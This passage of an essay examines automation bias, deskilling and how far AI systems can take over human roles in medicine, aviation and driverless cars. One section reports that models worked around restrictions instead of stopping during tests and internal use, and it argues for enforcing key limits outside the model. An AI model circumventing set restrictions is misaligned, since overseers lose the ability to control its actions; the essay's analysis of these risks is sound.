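People can also make the same mistake as the machine without seeing its advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors question simulated patients by voice, with an AI assistant either visible to them or running hidden in the background. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Counting every match as automation bias would have greatly exaggerated the problem, and the 17-point difference was not statistically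 significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it.

### From simulations to patients

These experiments differed from real practice in two ways that could have opposite effects on how many mistakes doctors catch. The advice was wrong in 30% or 50% of cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Frequent errors can make people more careful, so doctors who use a system that is nearly always right might catch fewer of its rare mistakes. But no patient was at risk, and people may check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone. The simulations therefore show that automation bias exists among trained professionals, but they cannot be used to estimate how much harm it does in ordinary work.

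Evidence from real care is thinner and more mixed. At NYU Langone Health, an AI tool drafted summaries of hospital stays in a pilot covering 100 admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that trainee doctors edited these drafts less than ones written by physicians, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Sánchez reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and that no more cancers surfaced between screenings in the AI group than in the other group. Some of the Swedish radiologists may well have made mistakes by following the AI, but the benefit was larger.

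### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

A person who usually has help may also get worse at working without it. Colonoscopy is well suited to studying this because hospitals record how many patients doctors find adenomas in, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether AI was used. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

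| Period | AI | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups differed in sex and use of sedation. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) warns that other differences between the groups probably remained. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

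The last row of the table, from The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, is also puzzling because trials usually find that AI raises detection, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. They may have lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower both figures. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, although they were too rare for a reliable comparison.

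Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
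| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the inexperienced nor the experienced Norwegian doctors did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the odds before. The Norwegian confidence intervals, 0.79 to 1.34 for the inexperienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced ones, exclude a fall that large. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection at one centre over three years. That study's team included developers of the AI.

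These studies do not quite contradict the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had permanently lost access to the AI, while the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it. Doctors who expect to have the AI again soon may look less carefully without it, then recover once it is permanently removed. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less careful doctor misses. A lasting loss of skill now looks unlikely, but a temporary one remains possible.

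Even a real loss might be worth accepting. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8 points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If doctors gain 8 points with the AI on and lose 6 with it off, they find adenomas in more patients overall whenever the AI is on for more than 43% of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 14). *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) also reports a gain, in a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in routine US care. In the Polish data, however, detection was lower than before whether the AI was on or off.

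### Practice without automation

The simplest way to keep a skill from fading is to use it. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator if that would be unsafe. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

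The direct evidence for skill loss is weak. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did about 47% of their colonoscopies without it, so if they did lose skill, a great deal of practice did not prevent it. Practice also has to match the task. The Air France co-pilots had flown many take-offs and landings by hand, but an aircraft handles differently at 35,000 feet, and they had never trained for false speed readings at that altitude.

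### Judging before seeing the advice

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the machine's will notice if the two disagree. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar ways of making people think first. The 199 participants in their online experiment chose healthier ingredients for meals with AI advice. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the AI's explanations did, but participants liked them less. Choosing ingredients is very different from diagnosing patients, so the results may not carry over to medicine.

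*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared showing 70 clinicians the AI's opinion before they gave their own with showing it afterwards. Both orders led to better diagnoses than conventional references did, and neither was clearly better. But the trial measured overall accuracy, so having clinicians judge first might still help in the rarer cases where the AI is wrong.

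Checking a computer's decisions also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Displays that show the machine's state

Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. As ice builds up on the wings, an autopilot can hold altitude by gradually raising the nose, and the pilot may notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor the plant's variables for unusual movements and to "fail obviously". She also thought displays could help operators check the automation by showing its target values.

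In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had pilots handle icing in a simulator with one of two aids. One showed where the ice was, and the other displayed commands for responding to it. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. Showing a machine's evidence thus makes it easier for people to disagree with the machine than showing only its conclusion.

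A display can also show how much to trust a particular answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

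This is the best evidence in medicine for any of these remedies, but the ratings came from three other language models. The ratings could alert doctors to errors that researchers had planted in one model's answer. They would help far less with a mistake that all the models made, much as Ariane's backup unit failed on the same number as the primary unit.

Explanations are a less dependable safeguard, because a persuasive one can increase trust in a wrong answer. Their effect may depend on their format. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

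### Removing the human step

Sometimes the best remedy is to automate the task completely. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Medicine has a few examples of removing the human step. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the condition. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model can score higher alone than when a doctor uses it. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases with a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.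 But somebody had already examined the patients and chosen which facts to write down, so the trial supports removing the doctor only from the reasoning step of a consultation.

Removing the person also removes a chance, perhaps a small one, to notice that the machine has gone wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been reading those alerts, but they saw one patient at a time and could not count the cases that produced no alert. Hospitals therefore need someone to compare a machine's results regularly with what happened to the patients, whether or not a doctor remains in the loop.

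## Which of these roles learned AI systems can now fill

The argument that nobody can list every situation in advance counts against rule-based automation, but it does not apply directly to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A language model will suggest a diagnosis for a combination of symptoms that no programmer considered. Only testing can show whether the suggestion is right, and researchers have now tested learned systems on some of the tasks in most of the five roles.

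### Setting subgoals in a diagnosis

Sheridan and Hennessy thought that a human supervisor would always have to set the subgoals. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, sets many of its own. The company published its latest results in the journal Science on 22 October 2026 and announced them under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. An earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the simulated cases work:

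1. A case opens with two or three sentences about the patient.
2. The system, or a physician taking the same test, asks questions and orders examinations.
3. A separate language model with the full case file answers, giving only what was asked for. If the file lacks a result, the model invents one that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was beside the point.
4. When the system or physician commits to a diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one.

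Within MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the last checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel suspected a poison available on the ward, asked about sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The same language model without the panel settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431.

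In the Science study, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

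The comparison on the hard cases is a little unfair to doctors, because it tested the system against individual physicians, and a real generalist with a baffling patient would call a specialist. This objection applies less to the system's lead on typical cases, which are closer to everyday work. Memorization is also unlikely to explain the results, because in the 2025 version the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended.

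The simulation, however, gives answers in tidy clinical language, whereas real patients forget things and somebody has to examine them. None of the hard cases involved a healthy person, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that was not there. That rate matters a great deal in ordinary practice, where serious diseases are rare. No one treated the simulated patients, so the scores don't measure whether patients would recover. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently.

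Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), they graded its diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission, and it matched and often outperformed the doctors. Language models do seem weaker at listing the possible diagnoses to consider first. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which they named the final diagnosis accurately but were worse at producing this list, which doctors need when they want to know what else might be wrong.

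A learned system can take over much of the planning within a case. People still set the overall goal, which here was a correct diagnosis at a reasonable price.

### One radiologist or two

Sweden's MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each breast scan. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

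Screening with AI found more cancers, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, from roughly two readings per woman to 1.1. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover interval cancers, those that screening missed and that came to light between rounds. Sánchez gives the figures.

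| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse on interval cancers, and the trial showed this. AusDoc's headline claim that AI cut interval cancers by 12% is stronger than the trial can support, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the extra cancers found may be of that kind.

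This trial is still the strongest evidence that a learned system can safely replace some human checking, because it was large, randomised and run in real screening. Its design also limits the damage from a wrong score. If the software rates a woman with cancer as low risk, one radiologist still reads her scans instead of two. The trial therefore does not show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans. It also does not show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from highlighting parts of them.

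### When a person improves on the machine

In a more common arrangement, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how well this works by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

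People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference. The AI was equally accurate in both.

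| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A person who can overrule a machine will correct some of its mistakes and spoil some of its right answers. Let m be the machine's accuracy, r the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then

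accuracy together = m(1 − w) + (1 − m)r

This is higher than m only if

r ÷ w > m ÷ (1 − m)

With the hotel reviews, people changed 4 more answers per 100 from right to wrong than they corrected. With the birds, they corrected 17 more per 100 than they made wrong. The AI had made only 27 mistakes per 100 birds, so people must have corrected at least 17 of them.

The condition gets stricter as machines improve. When the machine is 73% accurate, the person has to correct its mistakes at 2.7 times the rate at which they spoil its right answers. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 99% it is 99. A doctor who spoils just 1% of the right answers from a machine that is 99% accurate would have to catch 99% of its mistakes to break even. Few people could do that, given how often trained doctors follow faulty AI advice.

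The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, so the same researchers repeated it for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and their October run drew on 420 papers. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

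These averages cover very different tasks, and the second figure comes from the small share of experiments that tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. But two independent sets of studies agree, which is good evidence that keeping a person in charge of the final answer now lowers accuracy in some tasks.

The evidence against other ways of combining people and AI is weaker. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, as in MASAI, where the software sorts mammograms and radiologists read them. That comparison was exploratory, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance.

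People may also need a chance to learn when a machine is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies from 2024, found that most experiments gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in the studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback and worse results when they didn't. This evidence is also tentative, because none of the experiments was designed to vary how much people could learn.

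### Calling a person for advice

Driverless taxis handle most unexpected events on the road. When the software has low confidence in what to do, it can contact remote staff. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes this as asking for advice. For example, if traffic cones could mean that either of two lanes is closed, the car sends a question with its camera views, and an employee answers it or suggests a path. The software controls the car throughout and can reject the suggestion.

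In the usual form of supervision, a person watches the system and decides when to step in, but here the car requests help when it needs it. On the scale for AI agents, the employee is a consultant. The employee is busy with real questions and so doesn't have to spend long, dull periods watching. One person can also help many cars.

A driverless car can request human help only if it detects that it needs help, so a confident misreading of its situation will not trigger a request. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

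The remote staff also have to be available. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind in answering them, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A company can staff for the average number of requests, but an unusual condition can cause a whole fleet to send the same request in the same minute.

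### When a restriction gets in the way

A system that handles unforeseen events must also stop when appropriate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

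The report counts only actions that went wrong, so it cannot show how often a blocked model stops as it should. But it does identify a way of failing that rule-based automation does not have. When blocked, a model that has learned to complete tasks may keep looking for another route. The Ariane 5 units, by contrast, shut down in flight, when the rocket needed them, because their specification required it.

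People are valuable in an emergency partly because they can find another route. The Qantas 32 crew were right to leave the fuel valves shut because they knew what the procedure was for. But it is hard to tell an obstacle from a limit that somebody set on purpose. A pilot who isn't sure can often ask, and a model could too, but only if its training has made it more likely to ask than to carry on.

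Until developers can rely on that, they have a good reason to enforce the most important limits outside the model. For example, a learned system might choose the doses for a pain pump, while a simple timer in the pump blocks a second dose for ten minutes. The timer doesn't account for the patient's condition, which will sometimes be a drawback, but the model cannot override it.

### What a correct diagnosis is worth

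Learned systems can also lay out a trade-off between conflicting aims, sometimes in more detail than people could. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO with different spending limits. One version diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly with about $2,400 of tests per patient, while the most accurate version diagnosed 85.5% correctly with about $7,200 of tests.

The second version costs $4,800 more per patient and correctly diagnoses about one more patient in every 18, so each extra correct diagnosis costs about $86,000. That may be a low price for catching a cancer that would otherwise be missed, and an absurd one for identifying a rash that will clear up by itself. The figure leaves out the time the extra tests take and the pain they may cause.

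A language model could probably make a sensible choice here, and might even choose more consistently than a committee. It could estimate the harm of a missed diagnosis, ask what the patient fears, and compare the cost with what health services usually pay for a similar benefit. But the choice spends the payer's money and puts the patient at risk. Correctly predicting what they would agree to doesn't give the model the authority to agree for them, just as it wouldn't entitle someone to sign a friend's consent form for an operation.

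A system's competence to make a decision is separate from its authority to make it. Accuracy figures can show competence, but authority has to come from people entitled to give it. The European aviation levels for AI reflect this distinction by grading how much authority the user keeps.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

People can also grant a machine limited authority. In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor's decision on each one. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) explains that patients can get another 30, 60 or 90 days of medicine for chronic conditions such as diabetes if a licensed professional originally prescribed it. The permission comes from a 12-month contract between the company and the state (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

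Renewing a prescription continues a decision that a person has already made, but in October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. It was one of three new pilots that month (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review.

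| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Review the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Check a sample every week |

On the 1978 scale, this takes the system from level 5, where it needs a person's consent to act, to about level 7, where it acts and then reports. Loosening review in steps is sensible, but a clean record in the first steps is limited evidence of safety. If a reviewer finds no serious mistakes in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence), which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The short list of drugs probably protects patients more than the early reviews do, because it rules out the most dangerous mistakes. A pilot for blood thinners would need far more than 500 patients.

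The first pilot soon led to a dispute about authority. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic program, which the board considered itself best placed to judge. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, had told Fierce Healthcare that his department is "the entity that draws and redraws those lines all the time", referring to the legal limits on who may do what in medicine (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

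Evidence can help with the part of this dispute that is about competence. In May, for instance, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the renewal AI should need access to a patient's existing health record, and compared the benefits with how much information US prescribers normally have when they renew a drug. But even if the AI handled every renewal correctly, that would not show whether Utah's doctors or its commerce department should decide what a machine may prescribe.

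Taking responsibility for mistakes is the one role that AI systems get no closer to filling as their performance improves. A licensing board can take away a careless doctor's livelihood, but switching off a program only prevents further harm, since the program loses nothing and has no obligation to the patient. Whoever gives the system its authority also takes on some of the responsibility. To avoid a responsibility gap, the contract has to specify which people and companies will answer for the system's mistakes.

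### Good averages and rare failures

In some tasks, an AI system is more accurate alone than with a person involved, so requiring a human decision means accepting extra mistakes. In medicine, patients suffer from those mistakes. If a doctor's involvement makes the diagnosis less accurate, anyone who wants a doctor to approve every diagnosis should be able to say what benefit that approval brings.

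The other argument is that good average results are weak evidence about rare disasters. Airlines have about one accident per 629,000 flights. By the 3 ÷ n rule, an automatic system would have to fly almost 1.9 million times without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. By the same rule, even a perfect score on Microsoft's 304 hard cases could not have ruled out a disastrous mistake in one case out of 200. The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, which is not true in off-nominal conditions. Copies of one system can also all make the same mistake at once, which rarely happens among a thousand doctors.

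This second argument is sound, but it also applies to people. Boeing relied on pilots to handle almost every MCAS failure, though nobody had shown that they could. When nobody has measured the rare failures of either the machine or the person, uncertainty about those failures is not a reason to choose one over the other.

The two arguments can both be right about the same task. Suppose a machine is correct in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, and a doctor reviewing its answers wrongly changes 99 correct ones and fixes 50 of the 100 mistakes. Accuracy falls from 99% to 98.5%. But if each of the doctor's mistakes does one unit of harm and each of the machine's does ten, total harm also falls, from 1,000 units to 599. The review reduces total harm only if the machine's mistakes are more than about twice as harmful as the doctor's.
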